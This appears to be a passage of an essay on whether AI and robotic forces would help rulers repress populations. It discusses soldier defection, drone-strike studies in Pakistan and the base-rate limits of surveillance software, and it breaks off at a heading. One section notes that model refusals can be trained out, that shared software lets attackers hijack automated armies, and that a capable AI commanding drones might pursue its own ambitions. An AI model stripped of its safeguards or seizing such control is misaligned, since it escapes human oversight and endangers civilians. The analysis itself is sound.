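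Shirking alone can be enough to undermine repression. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) count soldiers who stand by and ignore orders to repress as defectors, and conclude that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. Automation would also remove shirking more completely than other kinds of disloyalty. A conscript can aim high or arrive late without his officer knowing, whereas a drone can record every order and every shot.

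Rulers have been winning more often even without automated forces. In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at about 50% over the century the book covers, but 33% in the last eight years of data, which ended in 2017. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 have succeeded, and 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the decline in nonviolent success from 2001, well before most of today's surveillance technology.

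Chenoweth, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), attributes the recent decline in nonviolent campaigns' success to changes in the movements as well as shrewder governments. Greater brutality does not seem to be the reason. Peace Science Digest reports Chenoweth's finding that although 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, against 80% between 1900 and 2006, mass killings of protesters became rarer in recent years. Movements have also shrunk, from an average peak of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s.

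Soldiers may find it easier to obey orders against a smaller crowd, because they are less likely to know somebody in it. Suppose a soldier has 50 close relatives and friends, and protesters come evenly from the whole population. If 2.7% of people are protesting, the chance that at least one of the 50 is in the crowd is 1 − 0.973^50, or about 75%. If 1.3% are protesting, it is about 48%. The chance is close to zero for a foreign soldier and zero for a machine.

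### Soldiers who would not shoot

On 8 September 1978 the Shah's soldiers fired into a crowd in Jaleh Square in Tehran and killed scores of people. But the protests grew, and oil workers went on strike. Many of the conscripts facing the crowds came from the same neighbourhoods as the protesters and heard the same sermons, and large numbers deserted that winter. On 9 February 1979 air force technicians at a base in Tehran mutinied, and armed civilians joined them against the Imperial Guard. Two days later the generals declared the army neutral. The Islamic Republic, whose forces fired on the uprising of January 2026, created the Revolutionary Guard partly because it did not trust the army it had inherited.

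In Leipzig, restraint came from officials as much as from soldiers. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through the city, where some 8,000 police, soldiers and party militiamen were waiting. Three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the party official in charge, could not get clear instructions from Berlin and told his forces to hold back unless the marchers attacked them. The Stasi had informers throughout the city's opposition, so the state did not lack information that evening.

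Tunisia's police killed dozens of protesters in the weeks before President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, but the army did not help the police. A popular story credits the army's commander, Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to open fire, though later accounts cast doubt on whether he received one. Ben Ali had kept the army small and favoured the police, so the generals had little to lose when he left. Some of the police also turned against him. On the last afternoon of his rule, the head of an anti-terrorism unit went to the airport on his own initiative and detained members of the president's extended family as they tried to leave.

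Robots would probably have made the most difference in Iran, where so many soldiers deserted. In Leipzig, a few anxious officials made the decision. A government that had automated only its riot police would still have had Hackenberg in the middle of the chain of command. For the first claim to hold, machines would have to replace officials as well as soldiers.

### Soldiers who did

China's leaders faced the same problem in 1989 and overcame it. After they declared martial law on 20 May, crowds blocked the first convoys on the outskirts of Beijing, fed the soldiers and argued with them until the convoys pulled back. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The leadership replaced and later imprisoned him. It brought in units from several parts of the country and kept many soldiers away from the news, while political officers told them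 they were facing a riot. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people and possibly thousands.

Brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, as Gates and colleagues observe, and no movement on that scale has challenged the Chinese Communist Party since. Three decades of rapid economic growth must have helped prevent one. The use of outsiders also explains only part of the army's obedience. The 38th was based about 150 kilometres from Beijing, yet under its new commander it did some of the heaviest shooting.

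Bahrain's rulers had recruited outsiders into their security forces long before 2011. The royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, so the state admitted few Shia to the army and police and hired Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. In February 2011 protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the United Arab Emirates arrived to support the monarchy. They mostly guarded important sites, and two days later Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout. The security forces stayed loyal and the monarchy survived, though smaller protests continued in Shia villages for years.

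### How far outsiders resemble machines

These forces are the closest past equivalent to machines that obey. A Pakistani policeman in Manama had no cousins in the crowd, might not speak its language, and owed his job to the royal family. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that this kind of social distance could reduce a movement's leverage over its opponents. Beijing and Bahrain support the claim about defection, because in both places a very large movement lost once the government found forces that would obey. But people remember these two crackdowns because they worked, so the two cases can't show how often such crackdowns succeed.

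Outsider troops served Britain less well in 1919 in Amritsar, in northern India, where fifty riflemen under a British officer, Reginald Dyer, fired on an unarmed crowd and killed at least 379 people. About half of the riflemen were Gurkhas, a force that Britain recruited mainly in Nepal. The soldiers obeyed, but the massacre turned many moderate Indians against British rule. Mahatma Gandhi later planned around reactions in Britain. As Chenoweth explains in Krugman (2025), *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, Gandhi expected the British public to find it intolerable when newspapers reported that colonial troops were assaulting peaceful demonstrators. Even if outsider troops feel nothing for the crowd, they may still answer to voters who sympathize with it. An elected government with an automated force would face the same voters, unless it could keep them from learning what the machines had done.

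Machines have one advantage over hired soldiers, who may have ambitions of their own. Medieval rulers in the Middle East bought slave soldiers called Mamluks from distant peoples because they had no local loyalties. In 1250 the Mamluks of Egypt killed the sultan and seized power. An ordinary drone has no ambitions, but nobody can yet promise that a highly capable AI system commanding thousands of drones would have none.

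A ruler could also deploy far more machines than foreign personnel. Bahrain had fewer than 600,000 citizens in 2011, so by the crude rule of 20 personnel per 1,000 people, controlling them took no more than 12,000. Iran had about 37 million inhabitants in 1979, so the same rule gives 740,000, and no ruler could have hired that many foreigners. If factories could make robots that did the same work, rulers could repress large countries the way Bahrain was repressed.

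But outsiders tend to know little about the people they are policing, which was the Russians' weakness in Chechnya. Rulers have therefore often had to choose between forces that know the population and forces that will shoot at it. Automated surveillance might remove the need to choose, which may be the most important thing it offers a dictator. But if the surveillance can't identify who is organising the resistance, a robot army would have the same weakness as outsiders.

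### The people who keep the machines running

One objection is that machines still need people to repair and charge them and to run their networks and data centres. In the earlier example, 80,000 robots still needed 20,000 technicians. Technicians can strike, desert or secretly damage equipment, and the mutiny that ended the Shah's regime began among aircraft technicians.

The reader who commented on Roff's post answered that there would be fewer remote operators than the police they replaced, and that digital records would make them easier to supervise. They would also work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could control them. If one guard could watch ten technicians, the 20,000 technicians would need 2,000 guards, so the ruler would have to keep 2,000 armed people happy instead of 200,000.

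This works well against the threat of a strike but less well against sabotage. A guard can see that a technician has stopped working, but not that the technician has left a fault in the software, and the ruler could ask few other people to check. Each technician also matters more than a rifleman, because one error can ground hundreds of machines.

Rulers also depend on suppliers. They can power their bases with generators, but their chips, batteries and software updates usually come from companies they don't own, often in other countries. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then, so a supplier's refusal may cause little more than a delay.

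These dependencies matter more for pacification than for a single crackdown. The Chinese army retook Beijing in one night, and a robot force could do that with charged batteries and the spare parts in its stores. Keeping a country quiet for ten years takes a working industry to keep the machines running. Davidson and colleagues would reply that the AI they have in mind could replace manual labourers as well as soldiers, and so could do the repairs too. That reply is consistent, but it assumes technology much more distant and uncertain than a drone that can pick its own targets.

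### Hijacking

Somebody else may still take control of an army that can't choose to change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who warn of perfectly loyal robot armies, also warn that people could seize such armies through backdoors, insiders or cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues add that military systems might share much of their software, especially if one developer's AI designed most of them in a hurry. A few flaws could then give an attacker access to most of the force.

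An army whose units all run the same software can fail all at once. Suppose a ruler has 20 human battalions, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing to act. On average he would lose 4, and the chance of losing more than half is below one in a thousand. If he instead has 20 automated battalions that run the same software, and an attacker has a 20% chance of disabling it, he has an 80% chance of keeping all 20 and a 20% chance of losing them all.

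Real soldiers influence one another's decisions, which is partly why the Shah's army collapsed so fast at the end. But soldiers had been deserting for months by then, and a ruler who sees desertions can make concessions or leave the country. A successful cyberattack on an automated force might give him no warning. He could protect himself by buying from several developers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend to democracies as a defence against coups, but he would then have to trust more suppliers and maintain more systems.

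The danger of hijacking is little comfort to the population, however. Protesters are unlikely to have the skills to take over a robot army. A rival general, a foreign intelligence service or the company that wrote the software might have them, but none of these would necessarily treat the protesters any better.

### Machines that refuse

Developers could instead build machines that sometimes disobey. Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to join coups. They also propose spreading control of military systems so that no single person can command enough of them to seize power. Some of this has begun in civilian AI. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

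Making AI soldiers obey the law is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because rulers who crush protests usually have a law on their side. China's government had declared martial law before its troops opened fire, and Bahrain's king declared a state of emergency the day before his forces cleared the roundabout. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, which voted the decree down about two and a half hours later. In Krugman's interview, Chenoweth largely credits Yoon's retreat to trade unions, whose threat of a general strike persuaded the people around him that the plan would fail. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and so avoided deciding whether the president's order was lawful, but an AI soldier would have had to decide before parliament voted.

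Armed forces may not want machines that make such judgments. According to Davidson and colleagues, military AI systems today only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Commanders have an understandable reason to prefer this, since a weapon that refuses an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one in battle. The Pentagon's coercive action against Anthropic over the company's safeguards suggests that governments may not tolerate refusals from suppliers either.

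A ruler with good engineers could also train the refusals out. People have already done this cheaply with models that anyone can download. Built-in refusals therefore protect better against an elected president who tries to stay in power using systems that other people built and inspected than against a dictator whose own engineers built the force from the start.

### Whether AI makes dictators weaker

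Contrary to Roff, the legal theorist Scott Veitch predicts in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He gives four main reasons. Outsiders can hack the systems from anywhere. The state can't control an AI agent with its usual methods, such as threats and imprisonment. An AI agent can only simulate loyalty to a party or a nation. And an economy that needs fewer workers will produce more citizens who are redundant and angry.

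The argument about punishment is weak. Governments threaten people with prison because they can't reprogram them, but they can retrain or switch off a program that misbehaves, provided they notice in time. The argument about loyalty is stronger. A drone that fires whenever it is ordered to doesn't need to feel loyal, but loyal officers also do useful things when no orders arrive, and a ruler's worst crises tend to be unplanned. We can't easily predict what an automated force would do if it received no orders from the capital, as when Hackenberg heard nothing from Berlin.

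Redundant citizens would give a regime more enemies. The other three claims are meant to settle whether those citizens could act against it. Veitch offers no case of a government that AI has already weakened. Roff was less certain than Veitch. She accepted that people might eventually rise up against automated terror, and thought that a leader's survival would depend on his technology, his foreign aid and his access to money he didn't have to raise from the population. She also expected that even a few successes would attract imitators.

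## Why studies of one campaign reach opposite answers

No government has yet run a fully automated campaign. The closest to a trial is the CIA's campaign in Pakistan, and studies of it reach opposite conclusions. The researchers worked from news reports of largely the same strikes, so much of their disagreement comes from what they compared.

The studies are hard even to sort into two camps. Saeed and Spagat list the economists David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique among those who found that strikes may have been counterproductive. But in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (2011), Jaeger and Siddique reported both rises and falls in Taliban violence in Pakistan, depending on the day and on how they counted.

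### What each study compares

| Study | Where it counts violence | Period, and time after a strike | What it counts | What stands in for "no strike" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Tribal areas, and up to 150 km around them | 2007–2011; mainly the same week | Attacks on civilians and other non-combatants | Weeks without a strike in the same agency | Fewer |
| Mir and Moore | Tribal areas | The programme as a whole, by month | Insurgent attacks and casualties | Areas where US drones could not fly | Fewer |
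| Mahmood and Jetter | All Pakistan | 2006–2016; the next 7 days | Terrorist attacks | Days when wind reduced strikes | More |
| Saeed and Spagat | All Pakistan | 2008–2016; one to four weeks | Suicide bombings | Weeks when cloud, rain or a base closure reduced strikes | More |
| Rigterink | Worldwide | 2004–2015; six months | Attacks by 13 groups | Strikes that missed a leader | More |
| Jaeger and Siddique | Pakistan and Afghanistan, separately | 2007–2010; the next 21 days | Attacks attributed to the Taliban | Days without a strike | Mixed |

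Nobody could observe how much violence Pakistan would have had without drones. Mir and Moore came closest by comparing parts of the tribal areas where Pakistan let American drones fly with parts where it didn't. Such a comparison can overstate the effect of drones if militants move from one area to the other. If five attacks a month shifted from the permitted area to the forbidden one, attacks would fall by five in the first and rise by five in the second, and researchers would conclude that drones had prevented ten attacks, though they had only moved five. Johnston and Sarbahi found no sign of violence moving to neighbouring areas, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

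Rigterink points out that neither of the two studies that found fewer attacks can say anything about violence far from the tribal areas. An invented example shows how much that could matter:

| Attacks per week (invented) | Without a strike | With a strike | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waziristan | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Other tribal areas | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rest of Pakistan | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Whole country | 40 | 42 | +2 |

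A researcher who studies the tribal areas finds that a strike prevents three attacks, while another who studies the whole country finds that it causes two. Both are right about what they measured. The first result matters to a commander responsible for Waziristan and the second to the government in Islamabad. The choice of what to measure would matter just as much for an automated system. If its operators judged it by the number of attacks near each strike in the week afterward, it would appear to be working, and they might let it strike more often while bombings increased in the cities.

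This example only partly fits the real studies. For each strike, Saeed and Spagat estimate 0.09 extra suicide bombings in the same week within 100 kilometres of North Waziristan, 0.18 between 100 and 200 kilometres away, and 0.17 between 200 and 300. Much of this increase was outside the area that Johnston and Sarbahi studied. But distance may not explain the whole disagreement. If it did, Saeed and Spagat should have found fewer bombings close to the strikes, and they found slightly more, although that estimate is weak.

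Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Johnston and Sarbahi left out attacks on soldiers in war zones, while Saeed and Spagat counted suicide bombings whoever the victims were. A group that stopped terrorising villagers and sent bombers against army posts would look calmer in the first study and more violent in the second. Johnston and Sarbahi use a similar argument to explain why Lyall, who counted attacks on foreign troops, found more violence after air strikes in Afghanistan. They also note that when Lyall looked at drone strikes alone, he found no statistically significant effect in five of his six models.

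The studies also cover different periods. Saeed and Spagat's estimates depend heavily on the closure of the Shamsi drone base on 26 November 2011, and Johnston and Sarbahi's data end two months before that. Strikes may have had different effects in the two periods, since both the campaign and the militants changed a good deal after 2011.

### Hits, misses and strikes that killed no leader

Rigterink's study, often cited as evidence that drone strikes increase violence, compares strikes that hit their target with strikes that missed, rather than comparing strikes with no strikes. Suppose a group carries out 10 attacks a month before any drones arrive. Fear of drones cuts this to 6, and it stays at 6 when a strike misses the group's leader. When a later strike kills him, attacks rise to 9, which is 50% more than after the miss but still fewer than before the campaign. Now suppose instead that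 the drones enrage people, so that attacks rise from 10 to 14, stay there after a miss and reach 21 after a hit. Attacks are again 50% higher after a hit than after a miss, so her method would give the same result in both cases, although the campaign reduced violence in the first and roughly doubled it in the second.

It would help to know what misses do by themselves, and Jaeger and Siddique offer some evidence. They estimated, in simplified form:

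Taliban attacks today = effects of strikes on each of the past 21 days + effects of earlier attacks in both countries + controls

They ran this analysis twice, once for whether any attack took place that day and once for the number of attacks. In Pakistan, the chance of at least one attack was 8.2 percentage points higher five days after a strike and 8.9 points lower thirteen days after. The number of attacks was lower by 0.12 after two days and by 0.13 after twelve. The two measures can disagree because five attacks on one day count as one violent day, while three attacks over three days count as three. A researcher can therefore find that strikes were followed by more violence or less in the same week, depending on which measure he uses.

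Jaeger and Siddique then separated strikes that killed a militant leader from those that did not. Taliban violence in Pakistan also fell after strikes that killed no leader. An attack was 13 percentage points less likely twelve days later, and there were 0.15 fewer attacks (about a quarter of the daily average) eleven days later. They concluded that strikes worked mainly by frightening militants and that losing a leader did the Taliban little harm. If so, the misses in Rigterink's study may have reduced violence too. A group that became more violent after a hit than after a miss could still have been less violent than it would have been without drones.

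This evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the 209 strikes between 2007 and 2010, only 34 killed a leader. The other 175 count as unsuccessful, but most were probably not aimed at a leader, and many killed the fighters they were meant to kill. Attacks may have fallen because those fighters were dead. Jaeger and Siddique also produced 42 estimates for these strikes in Pakistan, one for each of 21 days on each of two measures. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 42 would look significant by chance. Tests of all 21 days together suggest that strikes in general did affect Taliban violence, but the results for particular days are not very reliable.

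When they grouped the data by week or month, the effect in Pakistan disappeared. They also found no significant effect on suicide attacks, although the Taliban carried out only 80 of these in Pakistan in the four years. In the published version, Jaeger and Siddique (2018) add data up to September 2011 and interpret the unsuccessful strikes as a sign of "important vengeance and deterrent effects", whereas the earlier version had stressed only deterrence.

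The short, local fall in attacks is the best-supported of these findings, because Johnston and Sarbahi found it with one method and Mir and Moore with another. A rise elsewhere in Pakistan is plausible, but the estimates of it rely on doubtful instrumental variables. Jaeger and Siddique's weekly figures for the whole country don't settle the matter, because they would show no change either if strikes had no effect or if a fall in attacks in the tribal areas cancelled out a rise in the cities.

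### Opinion and recruitment

Data on recruitment could help decide between these readings, since critics think civilians angered by strikes join armed groups. Johnston and Sarbahi could not measure recruitment and call systematic data on it almost impossible to get, so researchers have instead asked people what they think of drones.

The most ambitious survey, *Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, 2010), was based on face-to-face interviews with 1,000 people in 120 villages across all seven agencies. It found that 76% opposed the strikes. Only 16% thought the strikes hit militants accurately, while 48% thought they mostly killed civilians, The American Prospect reported. Yet respondents showed little support for al-Qaeda or the Pakistan Taliban and wanted the Pakistani army to fight them. About six in ten thought suicide attacks on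 American soldiers were justified, but only one in ten thought so of attacks on Pakistani troops.

Shah objects that many residents had fled the region by then and that those who remained may have been afraid to speak against the Taliban. But his own sample has similar problems. He wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2016 that he could reach 147 people from North Waziristan in 2015 because an army offensive had driven some 800,000 from their homes, and that the sample was not statistically representative. His final study uses 167 interviews with people he describes in Lawfare as "well-informed adults", a group that leaned towards prominent residents. People who had fled the fighting and were living in government-held districts may also have been reluctant to praise militants.

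The 2014 Pew survey avoided both kinds of fear by leaving out the tribal areas. Of the Pakistanis surveyed, 66% opposed drone strikes, 3% supported them and 30% gave no opinion. Most respondents lived far from both the drones and the Taliban, so they knew the campaign mainly from the news. Their views matter if angry volunteers come from all over Pakistan, but they are little evidence of opinion in Waziristan.

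*Article Review 108* (Butt 2019), a review of Shah's study, lists four surveys of the tribal areas between 2010 and 2017, in which opposition to drones ranged from 59% to 76% and support from 6% to 29%. Butt accepts that drones may have been popular in North Waziristan, where the CIA struck most often, but thinks opinion across the tribal areas was mixed. A War on the Rocks author who interviewed people from all seven tribal agencies found that hatred of the Taliban turned into support for strikes. The exceptions included some poorer families and supporters of religious parties, who had some sympathy for al-Qaeda. Any recruits that drones produced might come from such families, which Shah's sample of prominent residents would largely miss.

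Tahir and Ahmad pointed out to Shah that majority opinion can't rule out blowback, because a few hundred recruits would be enough to cause it. Shah replied in Warscapes that they had no data showing that drones create terrorists, and that more than a dozen relatives of drone victims in his sample wanted redress, not revenge. The relatives' answers are useful, but any relatives who did join the militants were unlikely to be among the people he interviewed.

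Shah also cites a police survey of 500 detained terrorists in Sindh, the southern province that includes Karachi. They are closer to the right group, though prisoners may tell the police whatever seems safest. From all his evidence, Shah attributes recruitment to political and economic grievances, repression by the Pakistani state, and coercion of young men by armed groups. If coercion was a major cause, a group could keep recruiting from villages that hated it, and even strikes that angered nobody would not stop the recruitment unless someone protected the young men.

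Butt also objects that Shah defines blowback too narrowly. He quotes the journalist Steve Coll, who wrote that the Taliban looked for spies after strikes and executed local chiefs and their relatives "in the hundreds". Those deaths don't count as blowback if the word covers only new terrorists. Johnston and Sarbahi found slightly fewer attacks on tribal elders in weeks with strikes, but their averages imply only about 22 such attacks in nearly five years. If Coll is even roughly right, their data missed most of the killings, perhaps because few reporters could work in the villages where they happened.

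### Violence since the strikes stopped

The last recorded American strike in Pakistan was in mid-2018. In September 2026 the country had 225 armed attacks, the most in any month for 12 years, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Armed attacks in Pakistan reach 12-year high in September* (2026), which cites a Pakistani research institute. That was 13% more than in August, and deaths in the attacks rose from 158 to 259.

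If pacification means a lasting end to organised resistance, Pakistan has clearly not been pacified. Drones killed the Pakistan Taliban's first two leaders, Baitullah Mehsud in 2009 and Hakimullah Mehsud in 2013, and many of its commanders, yet the group is still fighting. That is evidence against any claim that the campaign had solved the problem by the time it ended, but it can't show whether the strikes reduced or increased later violence.

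The timing of the violence doesn't fit either side's account well. Violence fell sharply after the Pakistani army began its large offensive in North Waziristan in 2014, and it stayed fairly low for about three years after the strikes stopped. If drones alone had been holding the militants back, attacks should have returned sooner. But the calm should have lasted longer if drones had been causing most of the attacks.

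Violence in Pakistan began rising again around the time the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The victory gave their ally, the Pakistan Taliban, a friendly country across the border, and many of the group's members got out of Afghan prisons. These changes would probably have strengthened the group regardless of the American drone strikes ten years earlier. Supporters of the campaign can still argue that continued strikes would have limited the group's recovery, and critics can argue that years of bombing had made people more willing to join, but neither claim can be tested with national totals of violence.

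The total also includes attacks from a separate war in Balochistan, Pakistan's largest province, where ethnic separatists have fought the state on and off for decades. Their insurgency has grown deadlier in recent years, but the CIA's campaign did not target them. The number of attacks in Pakistan could therefore reach a record even if nothing changed in the former tribal areas. A fairer test would count only attacks by the groups the drones targeted, and compare places where the drones struck with similar border districts where they didn't. Even then, militants moving between the districts would make the comparison less clear.

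The September figures do show that some dangers on the ground have outlasted the campaign. The dead included 15 members of peace committees, local groups that side with the government against militants. Pakistan's security forces were also killing many militants, and 346 militants died that month in attacks and military operations. The army carries out more operations when there are more attacks, so the high number of militant deaths in a month with a record number of attacks does not show that killing militants causes violence.

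## Whether software can tell resisters from everyone else

The CIA could name the leaders it hunted in Pakistan, but it often knew little about the other people it killed. In signature strikes, its analysts picked targets by behaviour alone. An automated campaign meant to end resistance would have to find ordinary fighters, couriers and organisers, most of them unknown to any intelligence service. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that software can't do this across a whole population without making mistakes that hurt the ruler who relies on it.

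### The calibration dilemma

A program that looks for resisters gives each person a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the program flags many innocent people (false positives). They grow resentful, investigators waste time on them, and everyone learns that obeying the ruler doesn't guarantee safety. If the threshold is high, the program misses real opponents (false negatives), and the ruler may think the country is calm when it isn't.

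Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are resisters, and the program scores everyone from 1 to 100:

| Score needed for a flag (invented) | Resisters flagged | Resisters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 95 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The best threshold depends on what happens to the people who score above it. A threshold of 50 may be sensible if an official only reads their files, but if a drone kills them, even a threshold of 95 means killing more innocent people than resisters.

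Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to keep tightening their thresholds and then abruptly loosening them, as they think China did with its pandemic health codes.

### One hundred resisters in a million

The first row of the table describes a program that seems very good. It flags 99% of resisters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

100 × 0.99 = 99 resisters

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 innocent people

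Only 99 of the 10,098 people flagged, or about 1%, are resisters, because the base rate (the share of the population who are resisters) is so low. There are 9,999 innocent people for each resister, so even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" means little by itself, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of this population.

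Anastasopoulos and Lian use similar figures and conclude that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." But the arithmetic depends on the false-positive rate, and better software might lower that:

| False-positive rate | Resisters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
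| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The more careful claim is that better AI can shift the trade-off between missing resisters and flagging innocent people, but can't remove it. That is true as long as the program makes any mistakes, but better AI could still help a ruler a great deal if its error rates were low enough. A ruler who could catch 99 of 100 resisters by flagging ten innocent people in a million would hardly face a dilemma.

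Software can already make some easier distinctions, such as whether two photographs show the same person. The best face-matching programs wrongly match fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of good photographs of different people, and they miss few true matches. But a pair of faces usually contains enough information to make that distinction, while a person's phone records may not contain enough to show whether he is a resister. A man who drives to a rebel village every Friday may be delivering ammunition or visiting his mother. If he would leave the same records either way, no program can use them to tell which he is doing.

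It would also be hard to check that the false-positive rate was 0.001%. A tester would need to run the program on about 300,000 people known to be innocent, with no wrong flags, to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. Investigating a sample of the people flagged would take less work, but somebody would still have to find out whether each of them was a resister.

A false alarm matters less if it leads only to a closer look. The program with a 1% false-positive rate narrows the search from a million people to about 10,000 and misses only one resister. If each file took an investigator a day, 100 investigators would finish in about 101 days. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that such human checks create a bottleneck, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. AI would remove the bottleneck if it could read each file as carefully as a good investigator. This may be the most realistic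 way for better AI to help, but the closer look is useful only if it doesn't repeat the program's mistakes.

### Errors with a common cause

A ruler could require several kinds of data, such as call records, movements and online contacts, to agree before flagging anyone. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were unrelated, requiring two to agree would cut the rate to 0.01%, and requiring three would cut it to 0.0001%. In theory, this would solve the problem of false positives even with technology that is far from perfect.

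Different kinds of data are often wrong for the same reason. If a militant sells his phone, the buyer may inherit a call history, a record of movements and a chat group membership that all look suspicious. All three come from one phone, so they are not independent evidence against the buyer. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a war, when people often change numbers and devices.

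Suppose one in ten of the innocent people flagged by the first source have something like this in their records, which makes every other source flag them too:

| Sources that must agree | Resisters flagged | Innocent people flagged if errors are unrelated | Innocent people flagged if one in ten errors is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 1,001 |

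When the sources share errors, adding a third makes almost no difference, and adding a tenth would make even less. About 1,000 innocent people stay on the list however much data of this kind the ruler collects, and they make up more than nine in ten of the people flagged.

A source that goes wrong for different reasons would help. If a phone has changed hands, a neighbour might know, and voice-recognition software might detect that a different man is using it. Better AI can therefore remove some of the errors that sources share. It can do less to prevent a militant's brother from being mistaken for a militant, because the brother really does call him, visit him and share his friends.

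Officials can also introduce errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that local officials exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance and hide them when their superiors want calm. Records of past strikes would be especially dangerous training data for a program that selects people to kill. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as militants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. A program trained on such records would learn to select more people like those wrongly killed, while its measured accuracy stayed high.

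### Suspects and strangers

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying people a state already suspects, but they say that searching a whole population is different in kind. Mathematically, the two tasks differ only in the base rate, though that difference can be enormous.

Suppose informers name 200 people, half of whom really are resisters. The program with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 99 of the resisters and one innocent person, so 99% of its flags would be right, compared with 1% when it searched the whole city. Most of the narrowing would come from the informers, who cut the search from a million people to 200 before the program cut it to 100. This supports Kalyvas's view that selective violence depends on informers.

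A power without informers might start with the contacts of a known resister instead. If 20 of his 1,000 contacts are also resisters, a program with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 20 resisters and 10 innocent people. But the rate among his contacts would probably be well above 1%, because his relatives and old schoolmates resemble resisters more than most people do. At 10%, the program would flag 98 innocent people along with the same 20 resisters.

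### Whether obedience still keeps people safe

Kalyvas's argument about threats depends on how a person's risk from resisting compares with their risk from obeying, not on the share of flags that are right. In the city with 100 resisters, the program flags 99% of resisters and 1% of innocent people. Obeying is therefore much safer, even though almost everyone the program flags is innocent. If people knew these rates, a system that mostly killed the wrong people could still deter resistance.

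Residents would be unlikely to see it that way, however. They can't observe error rates, but they would hear that for every resister killed, about 100 people who had done nothing died too, and many would conclude that the machine killed at random.

Repeated scans could also add to the risk. If the program scanned everyone monthly and made fresh mistakes each time, an innocent person would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag within five years (1 − 0.99^60). If it made the same mistakes every month, only 1% of innocent people would ever be in danger. Those people, such as the militant's brother, could do little to protect themselves, and some might decide they would be better off with the rebels.

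Rulers can sometimes survive many false positives. El Salvador arrested more than 80,000 people in a campaign against gangs that began in 2022. President Nayib Bukele said in 2024 that about 8,000 of them had been innocent and were released, and he remained very popular. This is evidence against the claim that collateral repression produces a backlash. But most Salvadorans wanted the police to defeat the gangs, whereas a resisting population wouldn't want the government to defeat the resistance. A government can also release someone it arrested by mistake, but it can't undo a strike that killed the wrong person.

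### When one person in twenty resists

If 5% of the million people are resisters, the same program does much better:

50,000 × 0.99 = 49,500 resisters

950,000 × 0.01 = 9,500 innocent people

About 84% of the software's flags are now correct. Resisters become easier to identify as resistance spreads, but the ruler then has about 50,000 of them to deal with, plus 9,500 innocent people flagged by mistake unless he can sort them out.

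The CIA's campaign in Pakistan killed at most about 4,000 people, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count. Killing 50,000 in one city would be more than twelve times that. Imprisoning them would be hard too, because El Salvador, which has the world's highest imprisonment rate, holds roughly 2% of its population. If the resisters were spread evenly among households of five, killing or imprisoning them would take at least one person from about 23% of the city's households. The ruler would also lose many of the people who run the city's shops, buses and power stations.

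He could try to arrest or kill only the organisers, but the targets would again be rare. If 100 of the 50,000 resisters are organisers, a program that flags 99% of organisers and 1% of the other resisters will flag 99 organisers and 499 followers. Telling organisers from followers is probably harder than telling resisters from the general public, since organisers and followers go to the same meetings and know the same people.

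The ruler must also decide who counts as a resister, because a program can't. A woman who marched once, a baker who sells bread to rebels and a clerk who works slowly on purpose all resist in some sense. If the ruler includes them, the base rate rises and more of the flags count as correct, but the program is no better at predicting who will pick up a gun.

### Lavender

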